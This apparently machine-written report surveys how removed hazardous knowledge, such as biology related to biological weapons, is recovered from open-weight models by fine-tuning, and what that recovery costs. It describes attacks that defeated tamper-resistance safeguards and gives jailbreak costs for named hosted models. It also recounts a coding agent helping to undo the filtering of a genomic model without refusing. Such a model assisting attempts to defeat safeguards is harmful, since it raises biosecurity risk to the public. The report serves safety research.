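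Let p be the probability that the company releases the weights without removal, and q the probability that it does so with removal. Let f be the share of the harm from a release that removal prevents. Removal then does more harm than good if

q × (1 − f) > p

A weak safeguard is dangerous because a little false confidence can cancel out its benefit. If f is 10%, raising the chance of release from 80% to 90% is enough to make matters worse. Removal would have to more than double the chance of release to do the same if f were 50%.

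Estimates of how much removal reduces risk are little more than guesses. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* tentatively suggests that filtering or robust unlearning might make the bioterrorism risk from open models two or three times lower. If that is right, removal can't increase the overall risk from a company that would have released its model more often than not, even if it leads the company to release every time. The paper also says that companies releasing models able to help amateurs make bioweapons should at least filter out virology data, though this wouldn't eliminate the risk.

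Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro shows how hard it is to tell whether removing knowledge has changed a decision to release a model. As Maier explains, the company traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material at two stages of training, and removed it from both. It justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check this comparison because it rests on an internal test. Moonshot had already published the weights of K3, so it might well have published those of K3.1 Pro even with the higher hacking score.

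A developer can guard against false assurance by judging a release as if somebody will undo the safeguard. Wallace and colleagues did something close to this when they fine-tuned gpt-oss for maximum harm before its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for a different margin of safety for open weights, because most post-deployment safeguards are no longer available. A later fix helps only if the people who run the model install it.

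This practice answers the objection, but it changes the purpose of removal to reducing the harm from models that will be released anyway. A model that would be too dangerous with its knowledge restored should stay private, however well the developer filtered it.

### Where the two sides disagree

Neither side thinks that the price of computing will stop many people, or that removal will hold back a state. Their disagreement comes down to several questions of fact:

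- How hard is it to collect documents that restore hazardous knowledge, rather than the harmless proxy knowledge that researchers test?
- How soon would someone post a working copy of a filtered model with the knowledge restored, and could a beginner run it?
- How much ability does an attacker give up by using the best open model that still has the knowledge, alone or alongside a filtered one?
- Among people who could carry out the rest of an attack, how many can neither restore a model nor find someone to do it for them?
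- How often does removal lead a developer to publish weights that it would otherwise have kept private?

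## How much fine-tuning recovery takes

Since 2024, several groups have measured how much training it takes to restore removed knowledge. Their results range from recovery in two or three training steps to a safeguard that still held after about 10,000. Much of that range comes from differences in what they measured.

### What researchers count

A recovery experiment compares two models that differ only in whether the developer removed knowledge of the target domain. Researchers fine-tune the model without that knowledge on text about the domain, testing it as they go, and count the training tokens it needs to match the other model, called the reference. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery this way, as did Rathi and Radford in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

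Other groups fix the amount of fine-tuning in advance and report how much of the knowledge came back. If the model hasn't fully recovered it by the end, they learn only that the attacks they tried need more fine-tuning than they allowed.

Many papers count steps instead of tokens, but a step can contain any amount of text. Glarou and Jaggi used 40,960 tokens per step, and O'Brien and colleagues used 32,768. Step counts from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

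Researchers also have to decide what counts as doing equally well. They can use accuracy, which is the share of test questions a model answers correctly, or loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Loss suits small models because they often do little better than guessing on specialist questions. A model can recover on one measure long before it recovers on the other.

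The amount of fine-tuning measured in a study is only an upper bound on the amount needed, because another attack may work with fewer tokens. If the best attack in a study needs 2 million tokens, the true minimum could be anywhere from 2 million down to 2,000 or less. Glarou and Jaggi searched over learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and used the one that gave the fastest recovery for each model. This brings their measurement closer to the true minimum.

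A proof that recovery must be slow would be more reassuring than any number of failed attacks, but even the complete absence of the knowledge doesn't prove this. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the training data completely excludes a dataset, yet a single fine-tuning step is enough for recovery. Models that contain the same amount of information about the target can also recover at different speeds, depending for instance on the order of their training data. The counterexample doesn't show that real filtered models recover in one step, but it does show that a guarantee would have to cover how an attack changes the weights as well as what they contain.

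### TAR and the trouble with testing safeguards

In 2024, a method called Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) seemed to make unlearning durable. It first scrambles the model's activations on target text, much as RMU does. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks fail. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

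Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by repeating some of the developers' tests. They ran three of the original attacks five times each on a public model with TAR, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

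TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the other raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. In the repeated tests, all three raised accuracy above 60% in their best runs, close to Llama 3's score before TAR. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the claimed limit.

An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so a safeguard that works on most runs still fails. Qi and colleagues found that a small change to the training settings made the attack work much more consistently. TAR seems to have worked by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When a run avoided the instability, the knowledge came back. Even fine-tuning on harmless biology text restored most of the model's score.

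In an earlier version of TAR, some of the knowledge was accessible without any fine-tuning. That version scored about 25%, the level of guessing, in the test's standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full answers, the score rose above 45%. The developers' second version didn't have this problem, but it often gave nonsense answers to simple questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

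RepNoise, a safeguard meant to stop a model from answering harmful questions, had a similar weakness. Its developers kept the training examples in the same order in every test. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the best of five attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the learning rates they tried.

Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may still make attacks harder in some cases. They want developers to state which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as safe-makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a language model's safeguard would specify the kinds of attack, the amount of training and the number of attempts it can withstand.

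TAR's developers wanted to improve on methods that fail much faster. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities RMU had suppressed.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation, which trains a new network to copy an unlearned model's outputs, keeps the hidden knowledge out of the new network but takes a lot of computing.

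Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy to imitate the undamaged one. The damage follows this formula:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, the copy is unchanged. If α and β are both 1, nothing remains of the original weights and the method becomes ordinary distillation into a new network. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of the useful abilities, so the repair takes more computing. A developer willing to use more computing can therefore get more resistance. The value of β mattered much less than that of α.

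Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on 100-million-parameter models that they had trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the domain to remove. They attacked each model with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean text, tried several learning rates, and judged the model by the most successful attack. Resistance to these attacks rose roughly in proportion to the computing they used for the repair.

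In a second experiment, researchers removed multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. Resistance to relearning through fine-tuning improved meaningfully only once α, which sets the amount of damage, reached about 0.55.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it. Because this computing is in addition to that used to train the original model, UNDO makes most sense for a developer that already has a model. Many developers distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and unlearning the target domain first would add little cost for them.

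The results were less clear on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and tested it against seven attacks using the WMDP biology and hacking questions. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, which the researchers suspect was too little.

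*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make unlearning last without rebuilding the model. It found that existing methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and that fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Its method targets minor patterns instead, and resisted relearning substantially better on three datasets.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the removed material, models unlearned this way had recovered less of it than models whose weights were adjusted separately. Throughout fine-tuning, the best of them stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. An attacker with more than a tenth of the material might recover more.

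Other new methods don't aim to withstand fine-tuning. Fine-tuning undoes the one in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), but the developer can then reapply the method's change to the weights, and this works much better than it does with older methods. This helps only companies that keep their weights private.

### Filtering under a long attack

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest attack described here. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens. They fine-tuned these models on scientific papers about the target domain for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs changed all the weights, and the other two used LoRA, which takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights.

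The filtered models resisted fine-tuning throughout the test, both on multiple-choice questions and on the version that hides the options. They resisted it for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

The models had not recovered when the test ended at 305 million tokens, so these attacks would have needed more than that, though a better attack might need less. All four runs used the same learning rate, and O'Brien and colleagues reported the average result, not the best. TAR's failure shows how much such choices can matter.

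One attack alters the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the test hid the options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it relied on a general trick for multiple-choice tests and did not recover any biology knowledge.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models falsehoods. They had an AI model rewrite papers on the target domain in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes, and added the false papers to the final phase of training. The models seemed to relearn the real material slightly more slowly, but the improvement over filtering alone wasn't convincing. Training on the false papers often raised scores on the biology questions, perhaps because any text about biology helped the models guess.

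Filtering may protect only some kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data without toxic text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents. A model can produce abuse or comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact.

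### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

Circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful text, quickly gives way to fine-tuning but protects against some attacks that filtering doesn't stop.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Unlike models with filtering alone, those with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes such text wherever it comes from.

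Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it resist prompts with 16 example questions and answers, and direct changes to its activations. Circuit breaking lacks resistance to fine-tuning, so that resistance comes from filtering. The combination resisted fine-tuning at best slightly better than filtering alone, and it still failed when the attacker also supplied documents.

### Counting the tokens to recovery

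Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical knowledge in several ways. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model.

One study compared RMU with document filtering and two kinds of token filtering, masking and removal. Token masking lets the model read the medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaces them with a blank marker. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Token masking took 3 times as many, and document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

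Before the fine-tuning attack, the RMU model had the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of the model with token removal, but its loss fell steeply within a couple of steps. A developer therefore can't judge how long removal will last from how poorly the model performs at first.

The 13-fold figure is easy to confuse with the 7,000-fold slowdown that the same paper reports for token removal. The larger figure compares pretraining compute, so it indicates how little medicine the filtered model knows, but not how long it would take to teach the model medicine. An attacker doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, because the model already handles English and the fine-tuning text is all about medicine.

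Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has to start early. When they began token masking 40% of the way through pretraining, it was only about a tenth as effective, as measured by the slowdown in pretraining. If the same holds for hacking, filtering only the later stages of training, as Moonshot seems to have done with Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably gives much weaker protection than filtering from the start.

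In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported how much resistance a filtered model gains from pretraining steps that make it worse at predicting medical text. They ran one such suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones, which increased compute by about 2%.

In the largest models, with 1.03 billion parameters, the loss on PubMed papers recovered after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning with filtering alone and after 2.09 million with both filtering and suppression. That is a 20-fold increase, but only from two or three steps to about 51. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the number of tokens only to 0.15 million.

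Suppression did less damage than RMU or token removal to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject to be kept that was closest to the removed knowledge. Making suppression stronger helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the model got worse at everything else, while the removed knowledge took little longer to recover.

The two studies differ on how much better it is to filter tokens than documents. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that token removal took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, it took only about twice as much. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed a fifth of all the text to catch 99% of the medical documents, so token removal had less room to improve on it. Their models were also smaller and trained with a different algorithm.

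### Why filtering lasts so much longer in one study

Filtering held for 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and for 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, a difference of about 3,000 times. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | Biology related to biological weapons | Medicine |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 1.03 billion parameters |
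| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion tokens for the largest model |
| Measure | Correct answers to questions | Loss on medical papers |
| End point | A fixed 305 million tokens | The loss of an unfiltered model |
| Learning rate | The same in every run | The fastest they found |

How much fine-tuning recovery takes probably depends most on how recovery is measured. Glarou and Jaggi also tested how well their models predicted the correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on those answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When its loss on medical papers had fully recovered, the gap on the answers was 1.54. Fine-tuning had therefore made the filtered model as good as the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers, but no better than before at answering medical questions.

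A likely explanation is that predicting a research paper depends heavily on familiarity with how such papers are written. The models were trained on educational web pages, and the filter had removed the pages most like medical papers. In the largest models, this raised the loss on PubMed papers by only 0.21, so the filtered model gave the correct next token about 19% less probability on average. A few steps of fine-tuning could teach the model enough of the style and vocabulary of medical papers to close a gap that small. The unfiltered model used for comparison had no such fine-tuning.

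The target domains may matter too. Many questions about biological weapons depend on specific facts that appear in few documents, so a model has to be trained on the right document to learn the answer. Medicine is much broader, and it overlaps with the biology that Glarou and Jaggi left in the training data. Their filtered models therefore started with much of the knowledge needed to understand a medical paper.

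Model size is a less convincing explanation. The 305 million tokens were about 0.055% of the pretraining text in O'Brien and colleagues' study, and the 0.10 million tokens were about 0.0005% in Glarou and Jaggi's. The results therefore differ by a factor of about 3,000 in tokens but only about 110 as shares of pretraining text. But filtering did not become harder to undo as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew, so there is little reason to expect the fine-tuning needed to rise in proportion to the amount of pretraining.

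The attacks also differed in strength. O'Brien and colleagues might have found a faster one if they had tried more learning rates, but nobody knows how much faster.

The two results are compatible because a filtered model can learn to predict medical papers almost at once, yet still answer specialist questions poorly through a much longer fine-tuning attack. Attackers want answers, so the question test is the better guide to how much filtering slows them, even though it covers only harmless facts.

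Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest models to 16 million tokens. By then, the model with suppression was still worse at medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but no longer worse than the one with token removal. None of these studies reports how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one's accuracy on specialist questions.

### Larger models

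Glarou and Jaggi provide the clearest figures on how resistance changes with size. The table gives the millions of fine-tuning tokens that each model needed before its loss on medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
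| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Only suppression became much harder to undo as the models grew. Document filtering and RMU became slightly easier to undo. Token removal became slightly harder to undo, but in the largest model Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens instead of 15%, which may explain some of that increase. They also used weaker suppression in that model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

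Rathi and Radford express recovery as a share of pretraining, which makes every method look worse as models grow. The same happens with Glarou and Jaggi's figures, where recovery from suppression took about 0.017% of pretraining in the smallest model and 0.010% in the largest, even though the number of tokens needed rose fivefold. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the share fell fastest for RMU, so its disadvantage compared with filtering grew with model size.

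Larger filtered models are further behind unfiltered ones before an attack, as the slowdown in pretraining shows. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that this larger gap doesn't make them slower to catch up. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which also helps an attacker.

The other experiments can't show a trend across model sizes, because O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, and Lee and colleagues used two sizes on different tasks.

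All of these models are tiny compared with the ones that cause concern. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, is more than 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models and nearly 3,000 times the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again at large sizes, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents the filter misses.

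## What recovery costs in money, skill and time

An attacker needs rented computing, suitable documents, skilled work and time to recover the removed knowledge. Researchers have measured the computing much more carefully than the rest, and the computing is cheap for the models they have tested.

### Computing

A standard rule of thumb estimates how much arithmetic it takes to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

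For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Maiwald and colleagues convert operations into dollars by assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its maximum speed. On those assumptions, 10¹⁸ operations take about 50 minutes and cost about $3.30. The table applies that price to four cases from three studies:

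| Experiment | Operations | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 seconds | $0.002 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, same size, filtering and suppression | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 38 seconds | $0.04 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, filtering (not recovered by the end) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours | $42 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter protein model, filtering | 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

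Suppression during pretraining made recovery about 20 times as expensive, but this added just half a minute and four cents. Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts of fine-tuning small in absolute terms. The figures cover only the fastest run they found for each model, and an attacker would also have to search for good settings. Fifty trial runs against the suppressed model would take about half an hour and cost about $2.

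Cost estimates for the longest attack on a language model differ. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. One critic of open-weight safeguards prices this at about $200. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the 17 hours as the total for all four attack runs, so a single run would cost about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

The rule of thumb supports the lower figure. If a single run had taken 34 chip-hours, the chips would have worked at only about 10% of their maximum speed. If four runs took that long, they would have worked at about 40%, close to what Maiwald and colleagues assume. Even so, the attack bought with the $50 failed to restore the knowledge.

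For the protein models, the cost of recovery depended on which viruses the attacker wanted the model to handle. The table gives figures for viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, which took the longest to recover. In a 650-million-parameter model, recovering knowledge of that group cost about $14 to $15, compared with $4 to $6 for dangerous human pathogens and at most $2 for influenza A. An overall figure can therefore overstate the cost of recovering the knowledge that matters most.

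The recovered models also lost little quality. Fine-tuning on viral proteins made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues then trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model and an unfiltered one on laboratory measurements, and the two performed almost identically.

### Data

The fine-tuning data could cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. They base this on the cost of building WMDP, which was more than $200,000.

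That sum is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because most of it probably went on developing a test rather than on training text, and an attacker does not need most of that work. Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing 3,668 multiple-choice questions in three fields, or about $55 per question. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export law.

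O'Brien and colleagues used text from the same project in their attack, but it was a collection of existing research papers from PubMed. Gathering public papers is much cheaper than paying experts to write and check an exam.

In other ways, $200,000 could be too low. An attacker would be looking for the sensitive material that the project's experts left out. The experts could recruit colleagues openly, but an attacker would have to find reviewers who were willing to help and keep quiet. Without a reliable test, an attacker would also have trouble telling whether the restored model's answers were right. Knowledge that nobody has published may be unavailable at any price.

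Very little research shows how recovery depends on data quality. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding ordinary encyclopedia text to the scientific papers used in their attack didn't strengthen it.

In their protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some groups of viruses and found that the models got worse mainly at the virus families missing from the training data. Training on other families didn't make up for the loss. Fine-tuning without retroviruses, the family most affected by filtering, restored the model's performance on the remaining viruses at about the same cost. This suggests that an attacker needs data on the particular viruses of interest, but not a complete collection.

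Fine-tuning on data that a filter lets through can also restore part of the ability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). They fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins only, and its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, though only 33% on a second set of tests. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher than the fine-tuned filtered model.

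The data missing from protein models is mostly public and well organised, so it costs almost nothing to obtain. Nobody knows what it would cost to obtain the specialised documents filtered out of a language model's training data. If the documents are free, restoring a model like O'Brien and colleagues' might cost a few hundred dollars or less. If they cost $20,000, that would be 400 times the $50 spent on computing in the longest attack so far.

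### Skill and coding agents

Righetti and two colleagues ran a small experiment on how far a coding agent lowers the skill needed to recover removed knowledge. One colleague, Kamile Lukosiute, had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. Over a weekend in March 2026, Lukosiute used Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat a study that had partly undone the filtering of the genomic model Evo 2. The other colleague, James Black, was one of the researchers on that earlier study. Computing for the weekend cost about $760, and the agent cost perhaps another $100. Claude Code didn't refuse any of the requests.

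The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next letter of DNA. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives a perplexity of 4. For the viruses in the fine-tuning data, median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44.

The improvement on viruses held back for testing was smaller, from 3.60 to 3.09, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). If fine-tuning had no effect on unseen viruses, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The model was still improving when Lukosiute stopped training, so a longer run might have given a clearer result.

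The experiment has other limits:

- Another team had by then published code for fine-tuning Evo 2, which Black's team didn't have.
- There was no control group, so nobody knows how long the work would have taken Lukosiute without the agent.
- An AI engineer is not a novice at training models.
- No unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can say what share of the missing ability came back.

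Righetti and colleagues also think the restored model poses little risk, because other public models already do better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse.

During the weekend, a restart left the agent with no memory of its earlier work. It prepared the data again without a correction it had made the first time, which wasted an eight-hour training run. Lukosiute didn't notice the error at the time but later helped find it by asking the agent about it. Near the end, the agent hit a technical problem that Lukosiute didn't understand, and solved it after Lukosiute repeatedly encouraged it to keep trying. The authors describe this guidance as "not so much technically as motivationally" useful.

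Someone without Lukosiute's background might not have known which questions to ask. But persistence is much more common than expertise in computational biology. Righetti and colleagues also think AI agents may soon be able to do such work alone.

Agents may save an attacker the most money on labour. Black's study took several weeks, while Lukosiute's work took a weekend. At $100 an hour for skilled work, four 40-hour weeks cost $16,000 and a 16-hour weekend costs $1,600. The difference is far larger than the computing bill in any of these experiments, though some of it is due to the published code. Lukosiute also spent most of the weekend waiting for the training to finish.

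AI agents could also weaken safeguards that depend on an attacker choosing the wrong settings. Qi and colleagues broke the TAR safeguard by rerunning attacks with small changes, which is tedious for a person but easy to automate. Righetti and colleagues expect agents to take over this kind of work.

It is less clear how much an agent would help recover knowledge filtered from a language model. In the Evo 2 case, the agent used public sources to rebuild a dataset that Black's team had withheld. Viral genomes come labeled in a standard format, but documents about a hazardous subject are harder to find and judge. If agents learn to do that well, they will reduce the work of gathering data as well as the engineering work.

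### Larger models

One way to estimate the cost for a model larger than those tested is a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the known cost of restoring a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the estimated cost for a model with N parameters. The exponent k sets how fast the cost grows with model size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to restore if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

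The exponent k is 1 even if the number of fine-tuning tokens stays the same, because each token takes more computing in a larger model. If k is above 1, larger models also need more tokens.

Comparing Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models gives a rough estimate of k, the exponent relating recovery computing to parameter count. The largest model has 9.1 times as many parameters as the smallest. With document filtering alone, it needed slightly fewer tokens for recovery (0.10 million, compared with 0.13 million for the smallest) but about seven times as much computing, so k is about 0.9. With suppression added, it needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.39 million, and about 49 times as much computing, so k is about 1.8.

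The estimate for suppression is uncertain. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting in the largest model, and the exponent varies between about 1.3 and 2.4 from one size to the next. It is about 1.9 across the three smaller models, which share the same settings. The ninefold range of sizes is also too narrow to show whether the trend continues.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models give another estimate for filtering. Recovery took 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million parameters and 14–24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion, which puts k between about 1.2 and 1.5. The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens, since they learn more from each one. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had left them further behind, and this outweighed the faster learning. The cost grew more slowly between the two largest models than between the smaller ones.

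This result seems to contradict *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute. The two findings could both be right if k is between 1 and 2. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to model size, and a growing share means that k is above 1. When developers increase the text in proportion to model size, pretraining compute grows with the square of model size, and a falling share means only that k is below 2.

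The exponent makes an enormous difference for the largest models. Suppose that restoring a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $50 in computing, the price of the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models:

| Parameters | k = 0.9 | k = 1.3 | k = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | $400 | $1,000 | $3,200 |
| 700 billion | $3,200 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 trillion | $12,000 | $130,000 | $2.8 million |

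These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The last row extends the trend far beyond any model in the experiments, and nobody has tried suppression on a model of even 6.9 billion parameters. Many very large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so each training step takes less compute than their full size suggests.

Recovering removed knowledge also takes more skill when the model is larger. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model take up 6 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of 43 H200 chips. An attacker would have to run the training across many machines, which is much harder than using a single rented chip.

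### Falling costs

A barrier that is high enough today may not stay high enough. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these would reduce the cost of training a model to that level by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

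If costs fall by a factor r each year, a safeguard that is to stay above an attacker's budget B for T years must cost this much to defeat today:

cost today = B × rᵀ

For a budget of $10,000 and a period of three years, the result depends heavily on r:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today | Multiple of a $50 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | $27,000 | 550 |
| 4.2 times | $740,000 | 15,000 |

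The lower rate is probably more accurate for a model that is already public. Much of the progress in training methods comes from better ways to design and pretrain new models, which someone fine-tuning a released model can't use. Better fine-tuning methods would still make recovery cheaper, but their effect is hard to forecast because a new attack can cut the cost suddenly.

The cost of training AlphaFold 2 provides a check on these rates. Righetti and colleagues estimate it at about $1 million in 2021 and perhaps $50,000 in 2026, which implies that it fell by a factor of about 1.8 each year. At that rate, a safeguard would need to cost roughly $60,000 to defeat today. The comparison is rough because the 2021 figure uses a cloud company's list price and the 2026 figure uses a typical market price.

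By the same formula, a safeguard that costs $100,000 to defeat today will cost $10,000 to defeat in about seven years at the lower rate and in about a year and a half at the higher one.

A budget of $10,000 is also arbitrary. Having to spend that much would stop many people acting alone, but perhaps not someone already prepared to pay for laboratory work.

### Training from scratch as a ceiling

Removal, like any other safeguard, cannot make recovery cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker could train one instead.

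O'Brien and colleagues' model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training a model like this takes 2.3 × 10²² operations, which costs about $75,000. Their longest attack used about 1/1,800 of that computation, so safeguards could in principle be much better.

But the ceiling is a tenth of the $740,000 needed to hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years at the higher rate, so no safeguard on a model of this kind could last that long. At the lower rate, the $27,000 needed is about a third of the ceiling, so a much stronger safeguard might manage it.

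The ceiling on recovery costs is higher for larger models. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size and would reach $740,000 at about 22 billion parameters. Tamper resistance is therefore more promising for large models than for small ones.

The ceiling falls over time. The higher rate is more plausible here because someone training a new model can use every improvement in method. Evo 2 cost roughly $10 million to train. If costs fell 4.2 times a year, an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years and less than $10,000 in just under five. At 1.4 times a year, it would take almost 14 years to fall below $100,000.

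An attacker with a narrow purpose might also need only a narrower model rather than a full replacement, since most of a model's training text has nothing to do with the target domain. Righetti and colleagues point out that three MIT graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that predicts molecular structures as accurately as AlphaFold 3.

Training a model from scratch takes more skill than fine-tuning one, and the price of the final training run doesn't include the experiments that come before it. Righetti and colleagues note that for AlphaFold 2, those experiments could have cost more than the final run.

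If specialised biological models become cheap to build, other safeguards will weaken too. Keeping a model private or checking its users' identities will do less to stop someone from obtaining a similar one. Controlling the data would then matter more, because an attacker needs the data both to restore a model and to build one.

### The cost of getting past safeguards on hosted models

Someone who wants hazardous knowledge can also try to get it from a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers. This usually takes a jailbreak, a way of presenting requests that gets past the model's safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding one for four leading models in July 2026. They counted only jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field.

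The average cost of finding one was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second estimate, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, gives separate figures for each field:

| Hosted model | Biology | Chemistry, radiological and nuclear, explosives, hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | More than $14,200 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | More than $14,200 | $307–581 |
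| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The testers found no jailbreak in the cases where the table gives $14,200. They are 95% confident that an attacker following their method would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists.

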